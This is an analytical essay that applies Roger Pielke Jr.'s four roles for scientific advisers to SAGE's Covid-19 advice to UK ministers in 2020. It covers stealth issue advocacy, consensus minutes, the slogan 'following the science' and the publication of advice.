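# Scientific advisers in a crisis: honest brokers or issue advocates?

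## Four roles for scientists who advise government

Governments take scientific advice when a decision depends on facts that ministers and officials cannot establish themselves. The advice comes from standing committees, chief scientists inside ministries, witnesses before legislatures and sometimes researchers who volunteer it. People who study this work have long disagreed about whether an adviser should only answer factual questions, lay out what the government might do, or argue for what it ought to do. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr., who studies science policy at the University of Colorado Boulder, distinguished four roles: the pure scientist, the science arbiter, the issue advocate and the honest broker of policy alternatives.

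The COVID-19 pandemic gave these terms new uses. The philosopher Joe Roussos notes in *Roles for scientists in policymaking* (2023) that many governments said they were "following the science". Critics asked whether bodies such as SAGE, the UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, were informing ministers or steering them. Researchers who warn governments about artificial intelligence now face a similar question.

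Pielke came to the subject after working in both science and government. In the Free Mind Podcast's *Roger Pielke Jr. Podcast Transcript* (2023), he recalls working as an undergraduate among leading ozone scientists, who kept saying that the world would be better off if policymakers understood their science. He then worked for the science committee of the US House of Representatives, where people said that the world would be better off if scientists understood policy. The book's second chapter, *The big picture, science, and democracy*, credits its ideas to scholars who study science in society and says that most working scientists have never encountered that literature.

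### A visitor asks where to eat

In the opening chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, Pielke imagines that a visitor to a town wants dinner. A local resident, who is the expert because they know the town, can help in four ways.

A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no part in applying them to policy. The local in this role has no interest in the visitor's decision and hands over a copy of the US government's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*. The visitor learns what a healthy diet looks like but not where to eat. Pielke doubts that many pure scientists exist, because funders nearly always expect research to be useful. In a newsletter series called *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he gives the closest real example he can, a beginning graduate student who briefly gets funding to follow their curiosity.

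A science arbiter answers the decision-maker's factual questions without recommending a policy. The local now acts like a concierge. In Roussos's example, the visitor asks for the closest vegan restaurant, and the local names it without saying whether the visitor should want vegan food. Pielke's usual example from government is an expert committee that assesses a vaccine for approval.

An issue advocate argues for one policy, or a narrow set of policies, and so reduces the decision-maker's choices. Asked where to eat, the local says "go to this place" or, less restrictively, "eat Thai". The motive may be good, and Roussos points out that advocates may believe they understand the decision-maker's interests particularly well.

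An honest broker of policy alternatives sets out or widens the range of options, explains their consequences, and leaves the choice to others. *The Problem of Expertise in Knowledge Societies* quotes the book as describing this as "an effort to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice". This local describes the relevant restaurants and gives whatever information would help someone choose between them. Pielke often compares the role to a travel website such as Expedia, which lists flights and prices but does not tell anyone where to go on holiday. He adds that people get stuck on the word "honest", which refers to a commitment to lay out the choices. An arbiter or an advocate can be just as truthful.

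An outsider who reads only an adviser's answer cannot always tell whether the adviser acted as an arbiter or an advocate. Suppose the visitor asks for vegan food and the town has only one vegan restaurant. The local's answer settles where to have dinner, just as an advocate's would, but the local is still an arbiter because the visitor chose the criterion. If the local had privately decided that the visitor ought to eat vegan food and then named the same restaurant, that would have been advocacy. To tell which role the adviser played, the outsider has to find out where the question came from.

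The arbiter and the broker differ in how much work they do on the problem. Roussos likens the arbiter to a human search engine, whereas the broker tries to understand what the decision-maker needs and builds answers to fit. A visitor who does not know that the town has a night market will never ask the arbiter about it, but the broker is supposed to bring it up.

### Two views of science and two of democracy

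Pielke derives the roles from two older disagreements, one about science and one about democracy. A review of the book in American Scientist (2008) explains both, though the reviewer thought the resulting classification too simple.

The disagreement about science is between a linear model and a stakeholder model. According to the linear model, knowledge flows only from science to policy. Scientists establish the facts first, and those facts sometimes compel a particular policy. According to the stakeholder model, research meant for policy is never free of values, and the people who will use it should help shape it.

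The two sides of the disagreement about democracy are named after James Madison, the fourth US president, and the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider (1892–1971). In the first view, democracy is a contest of interest groups, and experts lend their knowledge to one side or another as any citizen might. In the second, the public takes part by choosing among options that experts and political leaders have prepared. *Model 7*, a guide for researchers on the Swiss science portal naturalsciences.ch, describes this second view as a competition of ideas among elites.

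Crossing the two disagreements gives four cells.

| | Linear model: knowledge flows one way to policy | Stakeholder model: users help to shape knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Madison: interest groups compete** | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| **Schattschneider: the public chooses among prepared options** | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

The pure scientist publishes findings and avoids politics. This role is thought to fit Madison's account of competing interest groups because the groups can take whatever suits them from the common stock of findings. The issue advocate takes a side in that competition. The science arbiter and the honest broker both help someone else make a decision. The arbiter still expects the decision to wait for the facts, while the broker expects to work out with decision-makers which facts matter.

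Pielke thinks the linear model is false, and much of the book's argument depends on his being right. *When Scientists Politicize Science* (Pielke, 2006) draws its evidence from the dispute over *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, a 2001 book in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg argued that environmental problems were less severe than campaigners claimed. Lomborg and his critics disagreed about the science of forests but agreed about which policies made sense. They largely agreed about climate science but disagreed about whether the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions, was worth having. The forest dispute suggests that people can agree on policy without agreeing on the facts, and the climate dispute suggests that agreeing on the facts is not enough to produce agreement on policy. One case cannot show how often either happens, but it is enough to refute the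 claim that settling the science must come first and will then settle the policy.

### Which role suits which decision

In a column of April 2007, Pielke explained how an expert might choose among the roles. His conditions amount to four questions.

1. Do people broadly agree on the values at stake, that is, on what they want the decision to achieve?
2. Is scientific uncertainty low, or at least manageable? Uncertainty, in *The Honest Broker*, means that "more than one outcome is consistent with our expectations".
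3. If the answer to both is yes, does the expert's information bear on a specific decision? An expert who means to guide that decision acts as a science arbiter. An expert who offers no such guidance is a pure scientist.
4. If people disagree about values, or the science is contested, does the adviser mean to narrow the choice? An adviser who does is an issue advocate. An adviser who would rather clarify or widen the choice is an honest broker.

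Both of Pielke's worked examples are set in an auditorium. In one, fifty people are sitting there when someone shouts that a tornado is approaching, and they must decide whether to shelter in the basement. Everybody wants to survive, so they agree on values. They do not know when, where or how hard the tornado will strike, but observation and forecasting can address these questions, so the uncertainty is manageable. The information also bears directly on a decision. A meteorologist in the audience should therefore act as a science arbiter and answer what people ask. *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007), by David Pannell of the University of Western Australia, makes the case slightly harder. In his version the basement is fairly safe, a purpose-built shelter some way off is completely safe, and being caught in the open on the way there would probably be fatal. The choice now depends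 on how many minutes remain, so the group needs a good forecast and has no use for the forecaster's personal opinions.

Next, the same fifty people in the auditorium are asked whether their community should permit abortion. The answer to the procedure's first question is no, which leads straight to the fourth. Facts about medical risk may matter a little, but Pielke argues that no amount of new facts would bring the two sides to agree. Pannell expects each side to use whatever facts suit it to defend a position it already holds. A doctor in the room who wants a particular law can argue for it as an issue advocate. A doctor who wants to be an honest broker can describe the laws a community might adopt, from prohibition to permission with various limits, and say what would probably follow from each.

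Pielke argues that much trouble starts when scientists treat a question like abortion as though it were like deciding how to respond to a tornado, and assume that more research will end the argument. Research can make matters worse, because efforts to reduce uncertainty often increase it. Even when research does reduce uncertainty, he holds, political agreement may not follow.

Pielke's procedure, read strictly, assigns most of the large decisions in a pandemic to the issue advocate and the honest broker, as he says it does most political issues. An epidemic is as urgent as a tornado, and nearly everyone wants fewer deaths, but people disagree about how much liberty, schooling and income they would give up to prevent them. Forecasts may also vary widely early in the spread of a new disease. Either the disagreement or the uncertainty is enough to rule out the science arbiter's role in a decision.

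The procedure gives little help to an adviser deciding whether to advocate or to broker. Its first three questions concern the situation and how the expert's information will be used. The fourth concerns what the adviser wants, so the adviser learns only that the answer depends on whether they wish to narrow the choice, which they presumably already knew. Pielke has views about which role is in short supply, but they come from his account of democracy rather than from the four questions.

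Time pressure complicates these roles. Pielke wrote the column partly in reply to Al Gore, the former US vice-president, who had told Congress that parents whose feverish baby needs treatment do what the doctor says. Pielke objected that Gore had left the parents out of the story. With time and several treatments available, a parent might want the doctor to explain all the options, including waiting. Yet he also allowed that a parent whose child is deathly ill might ask the doctor to make every decision. A frightened government may want the same from its scientists, which is closer to delegation than to any of the four roles. In Pielke's version, though, the parent asks the doctor to decide, which is different from the doctor taking over unasked.

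### Stealth issue advocacy

Pielke took the phrase "stealth issue advocacy" from Robert Lackey of the US Environmental Protection Agency. In the 2007 column, Pielke defines it as an attempt to reduce the decision-maker's options "under the guise of focusing only on purely scientific or technical advice". The stealth advocate argues for a policy while claiming to be a pure scientist or a science arbiter.

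Pielke's standard example is the claim, often repeated, that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has found that the world must cut emissions by 50% by 2030. The full claim is that emissions must fall by about that much if governments want a reasonable chance of holding warming to 1.5 degrees, a target they negotiated. Without the "if", a political choice looks like a scientific finding. Pielke told the Free Mind Podcast that people used "follow the science" in the same way during the pandemic, to press for action without being explicit about their values.

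The podcast's host, the economist Matt Burgess, then offered Pielke a different version, in which a scientist says the world will probably miss the target without the cut, explains why this worries them personally, and says they therefore want to stop oil. Pielke called that "perfectly fine". The science and the policy are the same as before, but a listener can now see where the science ends and can reject the scientist's values without rejecting the physics.

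Pielke thinks stealth advocacy is worse than open advocacy, largely because he thinks it erodes the authority of expert advice in general. When an adviser presents a value judgement as a finding, people who dislike the judgement have to attack the finding, and an argument about what to do becomes an argument about whose science is sound. Listeners who discover this also have reason to suspect the next adviser who claims only to be reporting facts. These arguments about the likely effects of concealment are plausible, but they are not measurements of its effect on public trust.

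An advisory body can end up in this position without much scheming. In 2005 a panel advising the US Food and Drug Administration voted to keep the painkillers Celebrex, Bextra and Vioxx on the market after concerns about side effects. Ten of its 32 members had consulted for the drugs' makers in recent years, according to a *New York Times* report that Pielke quotes. Those ten voted 9 to 1 for Bextra and 9 to 1 for Vioxx. Without them the panel would have voted 12 to 8 against Bextra and 14 to 8 against Vioxx. Pielke reads this as pretty clear evidence that the money affected the votes. The figures are also consistent with companies hiring experts who already thought well of their drugs. Either way, a panel that looked like a science arbiter gave answers that depended partly on who sat on it.

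Pielke is inconsistent about whether stealth advocacy requires intent. In his newsletter, the stealth advocate "seeks to hide" the advocacy, but in a passage of the book that Roussos quotes, the expert "may not even be aware" of arguing politics through science. The wider reading, which doesn't require intent, is more useful for judging committees, because minutes and press statements show whether a body presented a policy preference as a finding but seldom show whether anyone meant to.

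### Committees and advocates

Pielke qualifies the framework in two ways that are easy to miss from the book's title. One is that an individual can seldom arbitrate or broker alone, especially in a heated dispute. Experts often disagree about what the science says and which options exist, they all have biases, and hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy. He therefore gives both jobs to committees, ideally authoritative ones with good connections to policymakers. He repeats the point about brokers in the book's appendix, *Applying the framework*.

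A committee or its chair can still get the role wrong. Pielke criticises the IPCC for aiming to be "policy relevant, but policy neutral", which in practice means that it does not examine policy alternatives. He argues that decision-makers who want to know what a finding implies for action then turn to advocates, who have an interest in the outcome. Pielke also objected when Rajendra Pachauri, as chairman of the IPCC, called for support for the Kyoto Protocol, because Pachauri was using the panel's authority to promote a cause.

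The other qualification is that advocacy is legitimate. The book's closing chapter, also called *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, says issue advocates have "a noble role in any democracy". In *The Most Important Questions for Scientists to Ask About Advocacy*, Pielke says that scientists should advocate, but he calls the question of whether they should trivial and would rather ask why, how and with what consequences. He also accepts that honest brokers are sometimes unnecessary, for instance when advocacy groups together already cover the available choices.

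Pielke worries about open advocacy mainly because it takes scientists away from other work. While some scientists argued in the 1980s over whether to regulate chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, others were inventing substitutes, which helped persuade industry to accept regulation. Pielke suggests that the debate might have dragged on much longer if the inventors had spent their time on it. That can't be tested, and the example shows the value of inventors at least as clearly as the value of brokers. But it explains why Pielke wants fewer scientists to choose advocacy even though he calls it noble.

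### Four questions for an advisory body

In his appendix, Pielke invites readers to ask of each case what decisions the scientists face, whether values and facts are in dispute, and what would follow from each role. Those questions help a scientist who has not yet chosen a role. If a body has already given its advice, readers can use four other questions to work out from the record which role it played.

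1. Who set the question? If ministers or officials chose it, the body may have been a science arbiter, even where its answer left only one course open. If the members chose it themselves, they were doing more than arbitrating, and the reasons for their choice become part of the evidence.

2. Did the body give several options? An honest broker sets out more than one, with the likely consequences of each, and does not pad the list with courses that nobody could take. A body that put forward a single policy was acting as an issue advocate, whatever its title.

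3. Did the body state its values? Almost any recommendation in a crisis weighs one kind of harm against another. A body that says how it weighed them lets a minister or a citizen weigh them differently. Missing values do not matter much in a forecast of next week's hospital admissions, but they matter a great deal in a demand to close schools.

4. Did the body describe its own role correctly? A group that campaigns and says so is an open advocate. A group that campaigns and calls the result "the science" is engaged in stealth issue advocacy. The mistake can also run the other way: a committee may insist that it only answers questions when ministers are in fact treating its answers as instructions.

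## SAGE before the first UK lockdown, January to March 2020

SAGE is officially a science arbiter, which answers ministers' factual questions and leaves the decisions to them. This works if ministers say what they are trying to achieve. In early 2020 they mostly did not, and some of SAGE's scientists had to guess what the ministers' aims were.

The fullest evidence comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry chaired by Baroness Hallett. It heard from ministers, officials and many of SAGE's scientists, and in November 2025 it published its report on how the UK's four governments made their decisions.

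### How SAGE works

COBR, the committee that runs the central government's response to emergencies, normally activates SAGE. But according to the Government Office for Science, which provides SAGE's secretariat, Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, called a precautionary meeting for 22 January 2020 on his own initiative. He chaired that meeting and every later one. Sir Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, co-chaired because this was a health emergency. Hallett (2025), in *Core decision-making and political governance*, counts 105 meetings over the next two years and more than 350 scientists who contributed. Earlier emergencies had been short, and SAGE was not designed for one that lasted so long.

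SAGE has no standing members. The chairs and the secretariat invite people whose expertise fits the emergency. Participants debate the science. Observers from government departments may ask a question or clarify a point, and they are supposed to report back to their organisations. The Treasury and 10 Downing Street both sent observers, and Dominic Cummings, Johnson's adviser, sat in on four meetings in March and April 2020.

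Smaller groups did much of the detailed work. SPI-M-O brought together epidemic modelling teams, and SPI-B behavioural scientists. NERVTAG, a health department committee on new respiratory viruses, was formally separate but took on work for SAGE. Vallance accepted that organisers tended to appoint scientists they already knew. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol who took part in SPI-M-O, told the Inquiry that people from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the group. He thought a broader membership would have given more robust advice.

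The advice reached ministers through Vallance and Whitty, who often went straight from a SAGE meeting to COBR. They briefed ministers in person, and the written minutes followed. SAGE heard very little back. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, said both men were "scrupulous" about not telling SAGE what ministers had discussed. Hallett thinks this helped to protect the advice from outside influence. It also left the scientists unsure what their work was for. James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, said its advice often seemed to vanish into "a black hole".

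A decision in June 2020 shows the arrangement working as intended. SAGE estimated that standing one metre from someone carried two to ten times the risk of standing two metres away. Later that month, ministers cut the recommended distance to one metre and published a review that cited the severe economic cost of keeping people further apart. The Government Office for Science offers this as an example of where advice stops and policy begins. It is a good example because SAGE estimated the risk and ministers decided to accept it, giving their reasons publicly.

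The questions that SAGE received early in the pandemic were seldom clear-cut. Most came from the Cabinet Office secretariat that served COBR, but departments also put questions directly to the sub-groups. Vallance said that government often asked for more detail than the evidence could support, and Rubin found some early requests "unclear or vague". SPI-M-O's modellers also presented analyses that nobody had commissioned. Government therefore set many of SAGE's questions, but the scientists reworked or came up with many of the others themselves.

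### What SAGE advised

Paul Cairney, a political scientist at the University of Stirling, followed SAGE's advice meeting by meeting through its minutes and papers in *The UK Government's COVID-19 Policy* (2021). He found great uncertainty at the start. On 22 January SAGE knew the virus could pass from person to person but not whether it would keep doing so, and it could not say whether it would need to meet again. Six days later it estimated that each infected person infected two or three others on average, a figure epidemiologists call R. It thought cases were doubling every three to four days.

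In February SAGE judged that even a 95% cut in travel from China would delay an epidemic by only about a month. SPI-M-O considered many other measures, including school closures, quarantine and face masks, but said there was too little evidence to show whether any combination would delay it as long. According to the Government Office for Science, on 25 February SAGE considered a package of measures that had a realistic chance of bringing R down to about 1, the level at which an epidemic stops growing. SAGE warned that the package would slow the epidemic but not halt it. It also told policymakers that more research was unlikely to change its conclusions soon, so they would have to decide using the existing modelling.

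SAGE's papers for the next day set out a "reasonable worst case", meaning the worst that could realistically happen if the government did nothing. They assumed that 80% of the population would catch the virus and that 1% of those infected would die. In a population of about 65.6 million, that is roughly 52.5 million infections and 525,000 deaths. Another 3.6 million people would need hospital care, of whom about 541,000 would need ventilation. Cairney notes that these figures were as alarming as those in the Imperial College report of 16 March, which came almost three weeks later and supposedly changed the government's mind.

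SAGE still advised a gradual approach because it thought there was time. On 5 March it proposed that people with symptoms and their households begin isolating within a week or two, and that over-65s start shielding about two weeks later. On 10 March it estimated that the UK had 5,000 to 10,000 cases and was 10 to 14 weeks from the peak. By 13 March it realised there were more cases than it had expected, but it saw "no strong scientific grounds to hasten or delay" household isolation or measures to protect the elderly and vulnerable.

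Three days later SAGE changed its advice and called for additional social distancing as soon as possible. Johnson announced voluntary measures the same day. On 18 March SAGE said that the best-supported further steps were to close schools, places of leisure and indoor workplaces. On 23 March it put R at 2.6 to 2.8, and that evening Johnson announced the lockdown.

During the week of voluntary measures, SAGE's scientists could act as arbiters on whether those measures would control the virus. Modelling suggested that people would have to cut their contacts outside the home by 75% to bring R below 1. Survey data from 17 and 18 March, cited by the Government Office for Science, showed a cut of about 40%. Scientists could therefore warn ministers that the measures would probably fail, and leave them to decide whether to involve the police. Hospital admissions peaked on 2 April, ten days after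 the lockdown began. Dame Angela McLean, who became co-chair of SPI-M-O that March, pointed out that they should have peaked about a week earlier if the voluntary measures had been enough.

The delay mattered because the epidemic was growing exponentially. In mid-March SAGE thought that cases were doubling every five or six days, so they would more than double in a week. At the faster rate it had estimated in January, they would grow three- to fivefold in a week. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* concludes that the lockdown should have come a week sooner, and cites modelling in which England would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July. The exact number is uncertain because the model depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved, but it is much more certain that an earlier lockdown would have saved many lives.

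Cairney found from SAGE's minutes for March that ministers were not falling behind its advice. The Government Office for Science argues that if the country wasted February, the scientific advice was not the reason. The office is defending its own record, but it has a point about the data, which were so poor that Vallance said SAGE was to a large extent "flying blind". He also admitted that SAGE had tried to be too precise about the best moment to intervene. A minister who wanted to wait could have found support in SAGE's minutes as late as 13 March, but no longer by 16 March.

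### Guessing what ministers would accept

Edmunds told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O had been "slow to model the implication of lockdown policies in detail", which he gave as one reason SAGE was late to consider a lockdown. He explained, "It was not clear to me that such radical measures were politically acceptable." He now thinks the modellers should have spent more time on lockdowns in early March.

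Hallett treats this as part of a wider problem. The government had not clearly stated its objectives or its "red lines", and the scientists responded by being conservative about which policies they modelled. Ministers did have a broad aim, recorded in a note of Johnson's morning meeting on 2 March, of protecting the vulnerable while keeping "as liberal an approach for others as we can". But this was of little use to modellers, because it didn't indicate how many deaths would justify closing the schools, or whether the government would consider closing them at all. Officials in Wales had similar trouble. When Robert Hoyle, a science official there, asked about the strategy at his first meeting of the Welsh advisory group, he learned only that it was to reduce harm.

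The Government Office for Science gives a more flattering account, saying that by the start of March SAGE had identified measures that together came close to a lockdown. A government briefing of 8 March did list household isolation, school closures and "social distancing for all". This is compatible with what Edmunds said, because scientists can list a measure without working out in detail what would happen if a government used it, how long it would have to last, or how the country would get out of it. Edmunds's evidence on this point is also more persuasive than the office's defence, because he was admitting a failing of his own group.

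An arbiter who guesses what is acceptable narrows the choice without saying so. Suppose the visitor in Pielke's example asks for the best restaurant in town. The local knows of a superb one that is expensive, guesses that the visitor won't pay that much, and names somewhere cheaper. The visitor, who might have been happy to pay, takes this for a factual answer and has no reason to ask about a restaurant they have never heard of.

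A minister who receives modelling of household isolation and shielding, but little on a full lockdown, may assume that the scientists considered a lockdown and rejected it. The scientists may have done little work on it because they assumed the minister would never agree. Each side's silence then reinforces the other's assumption, though neither has decided against a lockdown.

SAGE's minutes of 5 March show how facts and guesses can be mixed. SAGE said that shutting restaurants and bars "would have an effect" but would be very hard to put into practice. That closures would have an effect is a scientific judgement. It is unclear whether they would be hard because people would refuse to comply, which SPI-B could study, or because a British government would be reluctant to give the order, which is a political judgement. Cairney finds that throughout this period SAGE's advisers considered both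 what would work and what ministers and the public would accept in a country used to light regulation of social life.

This was close to stealth issue advocacy on the wider definition, which does not require intent, because ministers received a reduced set of options in the form of scientific advice. It was not stealth issue advocacy in the usual sense, since there is no sign that Edmunds wanted a milder policy and used the modelling to get one. The government bears much of the responsibility, because it could have ended the guessing and did not.

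Hallett recommends that governments explain their strategies and objectives to their advisers. How much this would help depends on what ministers say. A goal such as keeping intensive care within capacity gives modellers a reason to examine every policy that might achieve it, but ruling out a policy in advance could discourage them from examining it. If ministers had announced in February that they would never close the pubs, the modellers would have had even more reason not to study the effects of closing them. Ministers would do better to state their goals early and rule out policies only after seeing the modelling results.

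### One agreed view

SAGE's minutes were its official written advice. The secretariat drafted them, Vallance and Whitty approved them, and officials across government received them after each meeting. The minutes were written as a consensus statement, a single agreed summary of the committee's view. This practice began with Dame Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the response to swine flu, which recommended that ministers should receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice".

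Whitty described consensus here as a central view of the science, with some indication of the spread of opinion where necessary. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, told the Inquiry how his group reached consensus on the value of R. Several teams produced estimates, and if one differed from the rest, the other teams asked why. The team might have used different data or assumptions. If its estimate still held up after questioning, the group reflected the disagreement in its stated confidence. Medley reckoned that reaching consensus delayed the advice by two days at most.

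The minutes did not always meet this standard. SAGE graded its confidence only occasionally, and Whitty told the Inquiry that it should have done so more thoroughly from the beginning. Hallett found that the minutes left out minority opinions, some of which could have been important. On 13 March, for instance, SAGE recorded that it was "unanimous" that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. This would have given ministers little encouragement to suppress the virus, which they were trying to do ten days later.

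Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh who took part in SPI-M-O, thought SAGE put too much weight on consensus. He argued that a single view gives policymakers too few options and so "will channel policy decisions along a particular route", whether or not anyone intends it.

Whitty accepted that this was a potential weakness but said that ministers had other ways to learn about disagreements. He and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister, and officials who observed SAGE heard the arguments. Hallett was only partly satisfied. A spoken briefing helps only the people in the room and anyone who gets a note of it. Officials could in theory challenge the minutes, but it is unclear whether they generally felt able to.

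Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, then a Deputy Chief Medical Officer for England, defended consensus on different grounds. He said that a prime minister given several conflicting scientific opinions would ask the chief advisers which one to believe. The government would then be acting on one person's view instead of a view that many experts had tested. This argument has considerable merit. Vallance recorded in his private notes that Johnson struggled with basic statistical ideas, and a prime minister who has trouble with relative risk is in no position to judge a dispute between modellers.

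Van-Tam's argument does not quite answer Woolhouse's, because Van-Tam was worried about giving ministers several views of the facts and Woolhouse about giving them too few options. A committee can agree on the facts and still present more than one option. SAGE could have given a single view of how fast the virus was spreading, followed by its best estimate of what would happen under household isolation, under school closures and under a full lockdown. Johnson could then have chosen a policy without having to decide which scientists were right. Consensus does more harm when scientists disagree about what a policy would achieve, and in those cases the minutes need to record the disagreement.

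The Inquiry took a similar position. Hallett concluded that the consensus approach was effective on balance, and that recording every variant of opinion would have been unrealistic in a fast-moving crisis. She asked for future minutes to give the group's level of confidence and explain the reasons for any uncertainty. She also said it would be useful for the advisory body to provide "a menu of options" and leave the choice to decision-makers.

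That would make SAGE more of an honest broker, although Hallett does not use Pielke's term. But changing the minutes would not be enough. Somebody has to decide which options to include, and if modellers leave out a policy because they think ministers would hate it, the original problem returns. A broker must also describe the consequences of each option. SAGE could do that for infections and deaths, but its remit did not cover economic effects, and the government had no equivalent body for economics. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that there was no estimate of the jobs or economic activity that would be lost with a lockdown or without one.

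### "Guided by the science"

Johnson said that "at all stages, we have been guided by the science". Cairney argues that ministers meant "our scientists". They relied on Vallance, Whitty and SAGE and ignored or excluded many other experts.

Cairney explains who had influence using categories from research on how interest groups deal with government. Vallance and Whitty were core insiders, whom ministers consulted routinely. The university scientists on SAGE were specialist insiders, whom the government recruited for particular expertise. Peripheral insiders were researchers who wanted to advise the government but had little effect. Outsiders tried to change policy through public pressure. The most visible were the members of Independent SAGE, a group of scientists that published its own advice.

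Insiders keep their position by following rules that are not all written down. They keep arguments private, make modest demands and avoid attacking the government's decisions in public. Some of SAGE's actual rules were similar. The Government Office for Science says that participants could speak publicly about their own research, but it asked them not to describe SAGE's discussions or draw policy conclusions from its minutes. Outsiders can say whatever they like, but in Cairney's account ministers usually no longer listen to them, or never did.

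This division had exceptions. Trish Greenhalgh publicly criticised both the government and SAGE for their caution about face masks. She also led an evidence review that, according to Cairney, contributed to one of the government's most important policy changes. By 21 April SAGE supported cloth masks for short periods in enclosed spaces where people could not keep their distance. The government made face coverings compulsory on public transport in June and in shops in July. Public Health England, the national public health agency, had a reputation for following the rules, but the health secretary still announced its abolition that August.

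Cairney's main finding is that government policy closely matched SAGE's advice up to the first lockdown. This is good evidence against the charge that ministers were ignoring SAGE, but weaker evidence that SAGE was guiding them. Advice and policy would also match if scientists trimmed their advice to what they thought ministers would accept. Cairney recognises this, and describes advisers and ministers as shaping each other's views. The minutes alone cannot show how much each influenced the other.

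### "Following the science"

Ministers also said they were "following the science". They used some version of the phrase at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020.

Hallett reports two main objections to the phrase. One is that it implied that scientific advice alone determined policy, when ministers also had to weigh economic, social and practical considerations. The other is that it suggested scientists held a single settled view, which made later changes of policy hard to understand. Vallance told the Inquiry that the phrase conflated advice with policy, and that people sometimes wanted to "slightly hide behind this". Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government decision-making, said that ministers used it as a shield when decisions were unpalatable.

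Ministers who claim to be following the science shield themselves by implying that somebody else has already made the hard decision. Anyone who objects to closing schools must then argue with epidemiologists, who have estimated how closures would affect the spread of the virus but have no authority to decide whether the benefit is worth the lost education. Having scientists stand beside ministers at the press conferences made this worse. McLean pointed out that nobody there represented the other kinds of evidence.

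The slogan may have harmed the advisers personally. In a press survey in late 2021, three quarters of the scientific advisers who took part said they had received significant abuse. Hallett says only that the slogan might have contributed. The evidence supports little more than that, since many people were angry about the restrictions for other reasons.

Robin Swann, who was Northern Ireland's health minister, rejected the criticism. He said that scientists offered advice, and politicians considered it and made the decision. That may well describe accurately what happened in private, but the complaint is about what the public heard. Johnson said that after a conversation with Whitty on 28 February he could see the limits of the phrase, because only elected politicians could settle the moral and political dilemmas ahead. His government continued to use the phrase for weeks after that conversation.

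The Government Office for Science calls the slogan "unhelpful" to the extent that it hides the difference between advising and deciding. Hallett is harsher, saying ministers used it in a way that obscured their own accountability. She prefers "informed by the science" but admits that even this leaves out the other things a government has to balance.

The slogan did particular damage because modellers on SPI-M-O had held back from studying lockdowns, guessing that ministers would not accept one. Ministers then told the public that they were following the scientists. Anyone who asked why the country had not locked down might therefore have found nobody in either group who had made that choice.

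### Publishing the advice

The public could not check any of this at the time, because the government's established practice was not to release SAGE's minutes until an emergency was over. Vallance told the Inquiry that there were also worries about security, and about confidentiality while ministers considered their options. The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the work of government, was responsible for the decision.

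Vallance pressed for publication, and now thinks that SAGE's papers and minutes should have been public from the start. The first papers came out on 20 March 2020, three days before the lockdown, and more followed on 30 March. On 4 May the government named the participants who had given permission, and on 29 May it published the minutes of all the meetings held so far. For more than four months, outside scientists could not read the minutes that ministers said they were following. This secrecy was a major reason for setting up Independent SAGE.

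Whitty agreed that publication should be the default but was uneasy about publishing names, because scientists who fear for their families may decline to advise. That is a good argument for withholding some names, but it does not justify delaying the minutes, which did not attribute comments to individuals. Hallett also noted that publishing SAGE's minutes while keeping the government's economic advice private made it look even more as though science alone was driving policy.

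Hallett therefore recommended that governments in a major emergency routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice as early as possible, along with the minutes of expert groups. She allowed exceptions for good reasons such as commercial confidentiality, personal safety, national security and legal privilege.

The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (March 2026) addresses the Inquiry's 19 formal recommendations. These do not include the menu of options, and the government passed findings outside the 19 to its policy teams. It promised to refresh SAGE's existing register of experts and, during 2026, to refresh how it selects them. It will also explore open calls for applicants as a longer-term ambition.

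It gives qualified support to publication, agreeing that transparency is important and saying that the Government Office for Science will try to publish SAGE's papers and minutes as soon as practicable. But the guidance now in force provides for publication only "as and when appropriate". The Cabinet Office adds that the government of the day would weigh the risks of sharing advice against the nature of the emergency, the maturity of the advice and public opinion.

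Some discretion is defensible, since half-formed advice could cause harm in an unfamiliar emergency. But the last two considerations go well beyond Hallett's examples. Advice is nearly always immature at the start of a crisis, which is when outside experts have the best chance of catching a mistake before it leads to deaths. A government that consults public opinion before publishing could also withhold advice because it expects people to dislike it. Under these terms, ministers in February 2020 could have justified withholding almost everything SAGE had written.

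## SAGE's advice on a two-week lockdown, September 2020

By September 2020, SAGE had less need to guess than in March. A national survey now showed how infections were spreading. Ministers had already ordered one lockdown, so modellers had no reason to assume ministers would rule out another. The government also aimed to keep R below 1, which modellers could use as a target.

### Infections rise again

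In a written statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Vallance described SAGE's growing concern. On 30 July it thought R was probably above 1 in England, and on 10 September it compared the situation to early February. Four days later the government cut the legal limit on social gatherings from 30 people to six. SAGE had given no specific advice on this "Rule of 6", and Vallance did not think it would be enough to bring R below 1.

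On 17 September SAGE put R at 1.1 to 1.4. According to the *SAGE 57 minutes* (2020), hospital and intensive care admissions were clearly rising, and without new measures they could overwhelm the NHS. SAGE had also considered a "circuit-breaker", a short lockdown with a planned end. Modelling indicated that two weeks of restrictions like those in late May could set the epidemic back by about four weeks. If infections fall during the lockdown as fast as they had been rising, after two weeks they return to their level two weeks before it began. Without the lockdown they would have grown for another two weeks, so the epidemic is four weeks behind where it would have been.

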